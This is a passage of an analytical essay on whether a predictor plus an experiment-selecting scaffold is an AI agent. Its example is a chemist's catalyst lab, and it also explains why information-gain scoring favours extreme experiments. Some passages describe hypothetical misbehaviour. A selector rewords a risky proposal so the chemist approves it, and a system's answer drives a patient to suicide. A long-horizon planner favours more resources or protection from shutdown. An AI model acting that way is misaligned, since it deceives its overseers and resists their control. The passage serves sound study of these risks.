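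Karnofsky also compared attaching a master program to hooking Google Maps up to your car, which he called neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. In a laboratory, attaching one is likely to be tempting, because faster experiments are much of what people want from scientific AI. Tallinn similarly predicted that competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't think it mattered much.

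In 2012 Karnofsky turned the idea into a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the relevant part. In his account, a *tool* and an *agent* both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could have used it as a tool by having it display its top answers with their scores. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything, and saw no reason to expect one to deceive its user. By these definitions, the chemist's predictor and selector are a tool as long as they only display their results. They become part of an agent when combined with the means of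 running the experiment.

Karnofsky also answered an objection that applies directly to experiments, which is that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and collecting data is a way of acting. He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed, except perhaps for a short list of safe ways to get more. If other data would help, its output lists what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. The developers could let the tool skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

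This comes close to the experiment cycle that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, and the last part of that cycle undermines the distinction. Each time the developers drop a review, they replace "show it" with "run it" for one class of experiments. If they drop every review, they have an agent by Karnofsky's definition, without having changed the predictor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, wrote a reply. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later look back at the exchange, lists two of his main points: tool AI is not trivial, and it is not obviously how people should or will develop general AI. Part of his case was that people often can't check the advice they get. If a system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein is supposed to cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. *Tools versus agents*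 uses a much easier case, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and anyone can see what is wrong with the first plan. A proposal at the edge of what chemists understand will usually be hard to check, like the DNA sequence.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders without a person approving each one, because asking for approval wouldn't be worth it. Karnofsky had expected general AI to run as a tool by default, but that forecast has been largely wrong. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described leading AI companies as focused on building generalist agents.

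Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, which gives people a chance to stop a bad plan. Tallinn and Yudkowsky showed that this protection depends on whether people keep the two apart and can judge what they read. The exchange left open how much safety human approval adds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about the question but had made little progress on stating the answer precisely.

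### Scoring what to run and scoring what to show

A commenter in the discussion below *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that the prediction step is ambiguous. The program could predict what will happen if people carry out an action, or what will happen if the program outputs it. In the first case the chemist is only the program's user, but in the second the chemist's reaction to the output is part of the outcome that the program predicts and the selector evaluates.

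Suppose the selector scores what would happen if the technician ran each experiment. With no fire penalty, it ranks C first, and the chemist's likely reaction does not affect the scores. Now suppose the programmers have it score showing the chemist each proposal instead. The predictor estimates that she would run B 95 per cent of the time but C only 30 per cent, because she can see the fire risk. Showing B then scores 0.95 × 0.531 = 0.50 bits and showing C scores 0.28 bits, so the selector shows her B.

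Suppose the selector can also choose the wording, and the chemist would run C 90 per cent of the time if the screen called it a "routine high-temperature run". The selector chooses that version because it scores highest, at 0.83 bits. The program now misleads the chemist, although it doesn't distort any probabilities and nobody programmed it to deceive her.

Yudkowsky's reply includes a grimmer example from one of his readers, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Here too, the system scores an answer by what happens after someone hears it.

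The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe would be good at forecasting how the chemist will react to a proposal, since its training covers the effects of releasing an answer. A carelessly written selector could use those forecasts to choose whatever text gets the chemist to comply. To prevent this, programmers can fix the format of proposals in advance and score only the effects of running the experiment. They can then use forecasts of the chemist's reactions only in the harm check.

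### Agency in the scaffold

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that science can do without agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The composition argument doesn't refute this, since picking the highest-scoring item on a list requires no such training. But a program that does this is still a planner, even if somebody wrote it by hand. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that repeated questions plus execution make an agent, and that combination is essentially Tallinn's master program.

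In Remark 3.40 of their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explicitly concede that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. Their reason is that the scaffold may consult an untrusted agentic model along with the harm check. This concession is narrower than the composition argument, because the agency in their example comes from a second AI model. They don't say there that a fixed formula for choosing experiments would be enough to make the system agentic.

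Other passages come closer to saying so by describing the predictor with its harm check as intentionally sensitive to consequences. They present this as compatible with a disinterested predictor because the sensitivity comes from an explicit rule in the scaffold. They also require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on the fixed data, static tests and the predictor's own harm estimates. Expected information gain is not among the examples, but it seems to fit the spirit of this requirement because anyone can read its formula.

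One choice that they allow shows how little it takes for a scaffold to influence the world. They want the scaffold to release a number $q$ that is still the right forecast after people have heard it:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if released. Suppose that laboratories ask whether palladium will run short next year. If they hear 0.9, they stockpile it, and the chance of a shortage is 0.9. If they hear 0.1, they carry on as usual, and the chance is 0.1. We can't choose between these forecasts by accuracy. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick the safer one, which is probably what most people would want. That choice largely determines whether there will be a shortage. The scaffold has predicted outcomes, scored them and acted on the best score, without anyone running an experiment.

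### Degrees of closing the loop

Karnofsky's two definitions leave out a good deal of the territory between a display and an autonomous laboratory. The same predictor and selector could operate in any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the chemist decides | What the selector decides |
|---|---|---|
| She reads a ranking | Which experiment to run, if any | The order of the list |
| She approves a proposal | Whether this experiment goes ahead | Which experiment she sees |
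| A machine runs one experiment | The set-up, and what to do with the result | Which experiment happens |
| A machine runs a series, with memory | The set-up, and whether to interrupt | Which experiments happen, and how each result affects the next choice |

A ranking leaves her the most control if it includes what she cares about. If the screen shows the chance of fire next to the information gain, she can pass over C and run B, in effect applying a penalty she never had to write down. If it shows only the information gain, C ranks first by a wide margin and she has to notice the danger herself.

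Approval gives her less control than it seems to, because she can refuse C but may never be shown B. If she approves 99 proposals out of 100, the selector's score has determined 99 experiments. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that she has stopped reading them. The lab could find out which by occasionally including a bad proposal and checking whether she rejects it.

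When a machine runs the top experiment without asking, the system is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though a limited one. It acts once and can't respond to what happens. The risk is that of the one experiment it runs, which is serious for C and small for A.

Repeated execution with memory adds feedback. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the scaffold can include every past result in the next query, giving the combined system memory. If the selector keeps running B, two results that agree raise the probability of the leading hypothesis to 98.8 per cent, and three raise it to 99.9. If one result favours the wrong hypothesis, later runs will usually correct the error. Whichever hypothesis is true, its probability tends to end up near 100 per cent.

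Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system shows a sign of intention if it reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. If only one of a thousand candidate experiments is informative, ten random picks would include it about 1 per cent of the time, whereas the selector would pick it in the first round. By this standard, the loop aims at knowledge even though no part of the predictor does.

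The risks also accumulate over repeated experiments. Suppose an automated lab runs one experiment for each of 100 questions, and each experiment is as risky as B. If the fires are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If each experiment is as safe as A, the chance is still about 10 per cent. A chemist who would accept 5 per cent for the whole series would have to limit each experiment to about 0.05 per cent, which rules out A as well. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the system's outputs in roughly this way, but anyone deploying such a system would first have to establish how the individual risks combine.

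A loop that looks only one experiment ahead still doesn't plan the series. Suppose the chemist has two days and can spend the first calibrating a sensor. Calibration reveals nothing about the catalyst, so it scores zero and a one-step selector never chooses it. But it would make the second day's run as informative as C without the heat. Calibrating first yields 0.92 bits in total, compared with 0.74 for running B on both days, so a selector that looks two steps ahead chooses to calibrate, purely as a means to a later experiment.

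Calibrating a sensor is harmless, but a selector with a long enough planning horizon could favor a second reactor, a bigger budget or protection from being switched off for the same reason, since each would allow more experiments later. Bengio and colleagues recommend a short planning horizon as one way to make it harder for an AI to form complex and dangerous plans. The one-step formula has that limit built in, but as a result it will never calibrate the sensor unless somebody tells it to.

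## Whose goal the combined system pursues

Researchers disagree about what makes something an agent, so whether the combined system is one depends partly on which definition we use. We can test four things in the chemist's lab: the predictor, the selector without predictions, the combined system, and the combined system together with the chemist.

### Three pillars and a broken symmetry

Bengio and colleagues call intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness the three pillars of agency. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

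The lab's predictor supplies the intelligence. The selector is a few lines of code that find the largest number in a column, so it contains a preference but knows nothing about catalysts. The reactor and the technician provide the affordances. Once the lab connects these parts, the combined system has all three pillars, though no single part does. Removing a pillar therefore helps only if the whole system then lacks it, and taking the goal out of the predictor achieves little if the selector puts one back. The affordances in this case are limited, however, to three experiments on one reactor.

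In their terms, a system that prefers one outcome to another breaks a symmetry. Expected information gain favours no explanation or result, because every score would stay the same if the chemist swapped the labels "poisoning" and "sintering", or swapped "survived" and "died" in every prediction. But the selector does prefer that the lab's records settle the question. If those records are part of the environment, the formula breaks a symmetry and the system has a goal.

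The formula also gives two equally informative runs the same score even if one of them starts a fire. The chemist would like the safer run to score higher. Adding a penalty for fires achieves this by making the system prefer one outcome to another, so by this criterion the penalty makes the system more goal-directed as well as safer.

The criterion also covers cases that hardly look like goals. Bengio and colleagues say that even a classifier has a preference if its developers put twice as much weight on one class. Suppose a classifier looks at photographs of used catalyst, and half of the photographs with a certain texture show sintering. Ordinary training teaches it to answer 0.5 for that texture. If the true frequency is $p$, doubling the weight on sintering moves the best answer to $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 here. The answers now reflect someone's arbitrary choice, but the classifier does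 nothing to make sintering more common. Slanting a report and trying to change the world both break a symmetry, but only trying to change the world involves choosing outputs for their effects.

### The classifier of chess moves

One critic of the 2025 paper pointed out that developers could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. The same model is a classifier if people call its outputs "classifications" and a chess-playing agent if they call them "moves". The critic concluded that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems.

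This example is persuasive largely because of the word "quality". A good move is one that helps the player win, so the labels already contain a goal. A model could instead return the probability that White wins after each legal move. A program playing White would choose the move with the highest probability, and a program playing Black the lowest. The same model can be used for either side, depending on the rule somebody adds for choosing moves. The lab's predictor is like this one. The objection therefore seems weak against the predictor but strong against the combined system, where the lab has added such a rule and carries out what it selects.

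Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They don't consider a language model goal-directed if developers have trained it only to model human text. But they accept that people can use it in a goal-directed way, by writing an agent's goals into its input at every step. A defender of the paper, who declined to argue for its exact wording, replied to the critic with a different dividing line. What is worrying about powerful agents, on this view, is that their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. If people plan to react differently, such an agent has to change its output. An honest predictor doesn't, because the truth settles its answer. (The defender set aside self-fulfilling forecasts.)

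Suppose the chemist has privately decided to refuse the purified-gas run. A selector that scores only what each experiment would reveal still proposes it, so it passes the defender's test. The result is less clear in an automated lab. If she closes the purified-gas valve and that fact reaches the predictor, the run's score drops and the selector switches to the cooler run, which provides information another way. She may be pleased about that, or she may have closed the valve because she wanted the experiments to stop.

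### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test for goals that doesn't require looking inside a system. As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes it, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Attributing goals in this way is called adopting the *intentional stance*.

A visitor who knows some chemistry could use the intentional stance on the combined system. She reads the candidate list, assumes that the lab wants to tell poisoning from sintering, and correctly guesses that it will purify the gas. To get the same answer from the code, she would have to run the predictor. The stance adds nothing for the selector alone, because knowing that it returns the largest number is enough to predict what it does. For the predictor, assuming that it aims to be accurate works well, but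 assuming that it wants the catalyst to survive would make the visitor's guesses worse. When the lab includes the chemist, the stance also helps to predict what the chemist will ask next.

But the visitor would make the same guess whether the goal belonged to the chemist or the machine. The stance also works on a thermostat, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts quite well when the heating will come on.

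### Would the choice change if its effects did?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test that defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is one, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

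The basic example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the experimenters change this so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left, provided it has a chance to learn about the change.

Kenton and colleagues add two checks. The first is that the system must stop adapting if its choice no longer has any effects, since otherwise it is adapting for some other reason. The second tests whether the system values a variable for its own sake, by cutting the links from that variable to whatever follows from it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it valued its position only as a means.

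The combined system passes the test. Suppose a plumber connects the purified-gas line to the ordinary supply and someone gives the predictor this information. The purified-gas run would now just repeat yesterday's run, so its score falls from 0.53 bits to zero, and the selector picks the cooler run, which scores 0.19 bits. If the technician ignored the selector and always repeated yesterday's run, every score would be zero whatever the plumbing, and the adaptation would stop. It would also stop if the recorder broke and the predictor predicted with certainty that every run would leave a blank record. So for this system, what happens to the catalyst is only a means to an informative record. If runs were scored by grams of product instead, a broken recorder would make no difference.

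The predictor's answers change with the plumbing too. The probability it gives for survival under poisoning drops from 0.90 to 0.05. But it would drop just as far if nobody in the lab read the answer, so the predictor is not changing its answer in order to affect what happens in the lab.

In *Discovering Agents*, the example closest to the lab is an *actor-critic* system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A diagram that shows only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which Kenton and colleagues consider plainly wrong in practice. Their detailed diagram treats both as agents, with the actor aiming only to follow the critic's advice and the critic aiming only to make accurate estimates. A coarser diagram treats them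 as a single agent, which has an incentive to influence both the state of the world and the reward. The actor and critic together can therefore pursue a reward that neither pursues alone.

The parallel isn't exact, because the critic's accuracy depends on rewards from actions its output helped choose, whereas the training that Bengio and colleagues require scores the predictor against a fixed dataset. One might still call the predictor and its training process an agent that aims at a good score, but nothing in the laboratory can improve that score. This difference protects the predictor, though it doesn't change the coarser diagram, in which the lab as a whole still picks experiments for their expected results.

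Whether a system passes the test also depends on how much of its history we include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

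Without a predictor, the selector is like the finished thermostat, since it picks the largest number even if the numbers are out of date. The combined system adjusts to the new plumbing without anyone redesigning it, but it doesn't adjust its score. If the chemist loses interest in the cause of the failure and starts to care about output, the system will keep choosing experiments for the information they provide until she edits the formula.

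### Measuring how goal-directed a choice is

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a matter of degree, and turned Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some utility $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options,

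$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the system's actual way of choosing, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever it knows when it chooses. The comparison policies $\pi'$ represent pursuers of $U$ at every level of competence, and each is as random as its level of success allows. For one decision they have the form

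$$\pi'(d) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d'])},$$

where $\beta$ (beta) is zero for a random chooser and grows without limit as the chooser approaches perfection. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards it has 0.69, which is $\log 2$.

The chemist's selector has three options, with scores of 0.53, 0.19 and 0 bits, and always picks the first. At $\beta = 5$ the comparison policy gives that option a probability of 0.80, and at $\beta = 20$ it gives 0.999. In the limit the probability is 1, so

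$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log 1 - \log \tfrac{1}{3} = \log 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

This is the highest possible value for three options, and reaching it requires three conditions. First, the best option must be unique. If two experiments tied for first place, even a selector that perfectly pursued information might run either, and the value for one that always ran the same experiment would fall to $\log \tfrac{3}{2}$, about 0.41. Second, the choice must affect the score, so MEG would be zero if the technician ignored the selector. Third, the selector must pick the best option in every situation the measurement covers.

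That last condition matters because a broken selector that always picks the first experiment on the list would also get $\log 3$ if we only ever saw it with this list. If we shuffled the list at random between rounds, the broken selector's value would fall to zero, while the working one's would stay at $\log 3$. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations measured, and they suggest that changing the environment, as in the causal test, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

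MEG measures the evidence that a system pursues a goal, not how strongly it is driven or how dangerous it is. Doubling every score leaves MEG unchanged. It rises to $\log 1000$, about 6.9, if the list has a thousand entries, even though the selector's code is the same. When MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small simulated grid with a cliff, the value for pursuing the given reward fell as they made the target area larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. A system that always picks the worst option also gets the maximum. In the example with the fire risk, the hot run was best for both information and arson, so a selector that always ran it would get $\log 3$ for either goal.

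The predictor's MEG depends on what we measure it against. It is zero for an event that the predictor's answer can't affect. Any deterministic system can get the maximum when measured against its own output, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful.

Their remark about systems that take instructions is more useful for deciding whose goal it is. They say we can fully appreciate such a system's goal-directedness only if we allow its goal to depend on the instruction. Suppose the lab has two experiments, each of which answers a different question, and the chemist asks one of the two questions with equal probability. If we looked only at the experiments, we would see an even mixture, which no fixed preference between them can predict better than chance, so the MEG would be zero. If we include her questions, it is $\log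 2$. The best description of the system's goal is "answer whatever she asked", and her question supplies part of that goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows how little behaviour can reveal about whether a goal is an end or a means. Suppose the chemist wants a longer-lasting catalyst, and the choice of experiment can help only through what the lab learns. Then the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards learning as towards the better catalyst. An observer couldn't tell from this comparison whether the system sought knowledge for its own sake or as a means to the better catalyst.

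### What the chemist decides and what the search finds

These tests show whether a goal is present, but not whose it is, because a goal that someone delegated to a system looks much like one the system acquired by itself. To determine whose goal it is, we have to look at where it came from and who can change it.

| What the chemist fixes | In her lab | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Why the catalyst stops working | What she will do with the answer |
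| The hypotheses | Poisoning or sintering | A cause that she didn't think of |
| The score | Expected information gain | Every effect that the score omits |
| The candidate list | Three experiments | Which one wins |
| The stopping rule | Stop at 95 per cent | How many runs that takes |

The stopping rule is the easiest to forget. If she stops at 95 per cent, two purified-gas runs that agree are enough, but if she stops at 99 per cent, she needs a third. Without a limit, the loop never finishes, because another imperfect test is always expected to add a little information.

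People who think the goal belongs to the user can point out that she chose it, can read it, and can change what the system pursues by editing one line. A selector that looks one experiment ahead has no incentive to protect its formula, since keeping the formula wouldn't make the next result more informative. Unlike an employee, it has no ambitions of its own. The user doesn't foresee every experiment, but people who delegate rarely foresee the details. A driver's destination is still her own when navigation software chooses the turns.

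In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made a similar distinction. They trace the main worries about misaligned AI to *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that the designers didn't specify and may not be able to detect from the system's outputs. By contrast, designers specify a formula in the scaffold and can inspect it directly.

This argument works only if influence runs one way, from the chemist to the score. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from manipulating people by having the systems maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. If developers build that model from past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people changes the model, and through it the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its own influence on people. A lab would have the same problem if it learned its score from the chemist's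 past approvals, because earlier proposals would have helped shape what she approves of. The lab can avoid this problem by using a scoring formula that she wrote beforehand.

The first argument against calling the goal hers is that the formula counts only bits, while she wanted to understand her catalyst at a reasonable cost and without accidents. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a factory with a quota for the number of nails, which produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to a quota by weight, it produced enormous useless ones. The planners had chosen both quotas and could read and change them, yet the factory was organized to produce useless nails, which none of them wanted.

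Being able to read the formula also helps her less than it seems to, because the choice of experiment also depends on the candidate list and everything the predictor knows. A predictor worth building would know a great deal that she doesn't. She could understand every symbol in the definition of expected information gain and still have no idea which experiment a search through a million candidates will return.

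The human in the combined system may be several people. The question might come from the chemist, the formula from a software supplier, the candidates from a program, the harm threshold from a safety officer and the deadline from a manager. Each person could defend their own contribution, but nobody chose the combination that determines what the lab does.

I think the first side is right about the goal and the second about the experiments chosen to pursue it. As long as people wrote the score and can change it, the goal of gaining information is theirs, and so is the responsibility for letting a machine pursue it. How far the chosen experiment is theirs depends on how well they could have predicted it. The lab could estimate this by replacing the random chooser in the MEG formula with the chemist's own forecast. Before each round, she would write down how likely she thinks the selector is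 to pick each experiment. If she gave the chosen experiment a 90 per cent chance, she gained only 0.15 bits of information from the search about what to run. If she gave it one chance in a thousand, she gained about 10 bits. A large number isn't necessarily a fault, because people use a search partly to find experiments they wouldn't have thought of. But it does mean that her choice of the score is poor evidence that she would have chosen the experiment.

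## Why the most informative experiment is often an extreme one

The chemist may not be able to foresee which experiment a large search will return, but the formula for expected information gain suggests that it will often use the highest dose, temperature or pressure available, because that is where the hypotheses' predictions tend to differ most. The very hot run, which scored highest in the fire example, fits this pattern.

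### A dose with no natural limit

Suppose she wants to know what a new additive does to the catalyst. She adds $x$ grams and measures the change in activity, $y$:

$$y = \theta x + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\theta$ is the change per gram, which could be good or bad, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is measurement noise. Before the run, her uncertainty about $\theta$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. The noise follows another bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$.

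Dividing the reading by $x$ gives an estimate of $\theta$ whose error has variance $\sigma^2/x^2$, so a bigger dose gives a sharper estimate. Bayes' rule combines the estimate with the prior by adding their precisions (a precision is one divided by a variance). If $v$ is the variance that remains after the run,

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant that cancels when we subtract one entropy from another. The gain is therefore

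$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\tau^2}{v} = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2 x^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the formula gives:

| Dose $x$ | Remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ (standard deviation) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

The score keeps rising as the dose increases, by about one bit per doubling once the dose is large, so the selector picks the largest dose in its range. Nothing in the model represents a blocked reactor or a runaway reaction.

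The same thing happens when she fits a straight line with an unknown starting level, for instance activity against temperature between 200 and 300 degrees. The variance of the estimated slope is $\sigma^2 / \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average temperature of her runs. Spreading out the runs increases the sum, which is largest when half of them are at 200 degrees and half at 300. This is a classical result in experimental design. Ten runs split between the two ends estimate the slope about as precisely as 28 runs at evenly spaced temperatures.

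The theorem in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) covers a wider class of scores. If the model is linear and the score rises with both the predicted result and its uncertainty, the highest-scoring point lies on the edge of the search space.

Runs at only two temperatures can't show whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, warned that criteria of this kind assume the true explanation is among the hypotheses, and that this may be their main weakness. If the chemist suspects a curve, she has to include curves in her hypotheses, and then some runs at intermediate temperatures will score well.

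### When the middle teaches more

The argument for extremes fails when the response levels off. Suppose the chemist knows that sulphur kills the catalyst and wants to find the dose at which half of her samples die. She has two equally likely hypotheses, that this dose is 4 units or that it is 6. Under each, the chance of death follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 over a few units. A test at 5 units gives an expected 0.16 bits of information. A test at 0 or 10 units gives only 0.005 bits, because both hypotheses predict that almost every sample will survive the low dose and die at the high one.

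Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, gives the general formula for yes-or-no responses of this kind. If $f$ is the chance of a "yes" at some dose and $f'$ is the steepness of the curve there, the information about the threshold is proportional to

$$\frac{(f')^2}{f(1-f)} .$$

For the logistic curve this is proportional to $f(1-f)$, so a dose that kills half the samples is about 25 times as informative as one that kills 99 per cent. Paninski similarly points out that neuroscientists often look for the stimulus that makes a nerve cell fire fastest, although they often learn the least about how the cell works from that stimulus.

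Whether saturation removes the pull toward extremes depends on what she wants to know. Lecture slides from LTCC, a London centre that teaches mathematics to doctoral students, work through the standard curve for enzyme reactions, $V S/(K+S)$. The rate rises with the concentration $S$ and levels off at a maximum $V$, and $K$ is the concentration at which the rate is half of $V$. The next table shows how strongly the measured rate responds to a small change in $V$ or $K$ when both equal 1.

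| Concentration $S$ | Sensitivity to the maximum rate $V$ | Sensitivity to $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |

If $V$ is already known, the best concentration for estimating $K$ is 1. The best concentration for estimating $V$ is the highest possible, although going from 10 to 100 adds very little information. With several unknowns, the best design may need both kinds of point. Fang and Hedayat (2008) studied a drug-response model with four unknown parameters and a saturating component, and found that the most efficient design for it uses four points, including both ends of the allowed range.

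An extreme setting is most informative when a stronger intervention widens the gap between the hypotheses' predictions faster than it increases the noise, because the information gain depends on the ratio of that gap to the noise. In the additive example, suppose that large doses make the mixture froth and shake the sensor, so that the noise at a dose of $x$ grams has a standard deviation of $1 + 0.01x^2$. Ten grams then gives 2.4 bits, while 1 gram and 100 grams give 0.5 bits each. If the standard deviation equalled the dose, every dose would give 0.5 bits.

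A yes-or-no result can supply at most one bit, so a run even hotter than the 0.92-bit run in the fire example could add at most 0.08 bits. A selector with no penalty for harm would still choose the hotter run for that small gain, but even a modest penalty could be enough to prevent it.

### Corners and edges

Uncertainty also favors extreme experiments. Researchers have studied this effect mainly in *Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for finding the best settings of a slow or expensive process in few trials. These methods usually fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untested setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the candidates for the next trial, usually by combining the predicted result with its uncertainty.

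The uncertainty is smallest near past trials and grows with distance from them. A setting in the middle of the range can have past trials on every side, but at an edge they can lie on one side only. With three settings, such as temperature, pressure and hydrogen flow, the range is a box, and from one of its corners only an eighth of the surrounding space lies inside it. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, identify this cut-off neighbourhood as the cause of a long-known tendency to over-sample the boundary. They show that it affects expected information gain directly. In a Gaussian process with constant noise, the expected gain from a single measurement is

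$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{s^2 + \sigma^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the model's variance at that setting. (The additive is a special case, with $s^2 = \tau^2x^2$.) The most informative point is simply the one with the largest variance, and that is usually in a corner.

The effect is large. *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (Bånkestad and Sjölund, 2026) tested it on an artificial landscape with several dips of identical shape, near a corner, an edge, a face and the middle of the box. A different dip was the deepest, and so the right answer, in each version. With three settings, the corners made up 2.5 per cent of the box but received 60 per cent of the first five trials after the initial ones, while the interior made up 35 per cent and received 2 per cent. These shares barely depended on where the deepest dip was. When it was near a corner, the standard rule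 found its neighbourhood in 83 per cent of runs, against 17 to 33 per cent for rules that corrected for location. When the deepest dip was in the interior, the standard rule found its neighbourhood in 19 per cent of runs, against 50 to 69 per cent for the corrected rules.

An experiment at a corner, where every setting is at its highest or lowest allowed value, may provide the answer, but the rule selects corners whether or not they do. In a chemical plant, one of the eight corners has the temperature, pressure and hydrogen flow all at their highest, and the engineers who approved each range separately may never have considered that combination.

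An optimizer can favor extreme points even when its model is correct. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimizer that had the exact statistical process used to generate the test function, and it still spent its early trials on the corners of a grid of 1,331 points. It needed about 94 trials in total to find the best point when it started from one random trial, but about 76 when it started from 16, because scattered early trials had already reduced the uncertainty near the corners. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible version of the whole function at random and tests that version's best point. Its performance depended far less on the starting trials, though it was worse overall in their tests.

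Not all the evidence supports this. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) proves that expected improvement, a popular acquisition function, does not favor the most uncertain trials when the model has almost no information beyond its past trials. That result concerns problems with many settings and a score that rewards good outcomes. It doesn't apply to a selector that scores only information, because that score depends entirely on uncertainty.

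Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026) draw another consequence from the same formula in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*. If the model's own settings stay fixed, $s^2$ depends on where past trials took place and not on their results. A computer could therefore choose the whole series of experiments before the lab has measured anything. Such a loop pursues information in the sense of the earlier tests, but its results don't affect which experiments it chooses. Its route through the box, including its tendency to favour corners, comes from the geometry of the box rather than from a choice anyone in the lab made.

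#### Corrections for the boundary

Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) proposed one of several corrections in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*. They reasoned that people usually set the search range generously, so the best setting is probably inside it. When the acquisition function picks a point within 1 per cent of an edge, their program doesn't run the trial. Instead, it adds an artificial observation to the model that results get worse towards that edge, then picks another point. On 100 random test functions with three settings, this did at least as well as the standard method. The assumption behind it is reasonable in a search for the best catalyst, but makes much less sense when the aim is to learn how the catalyst behaves across the whole range.

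*A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) adds that this method is hardly feasible with many settings. Twenty settings give a box with more than a million corners. *BOCK* (2018) changes the geometry of the model so that fewer trials fall near the boundary. Jarl and colleagues leave the predictions unchanged and scale down the score near the boundary.

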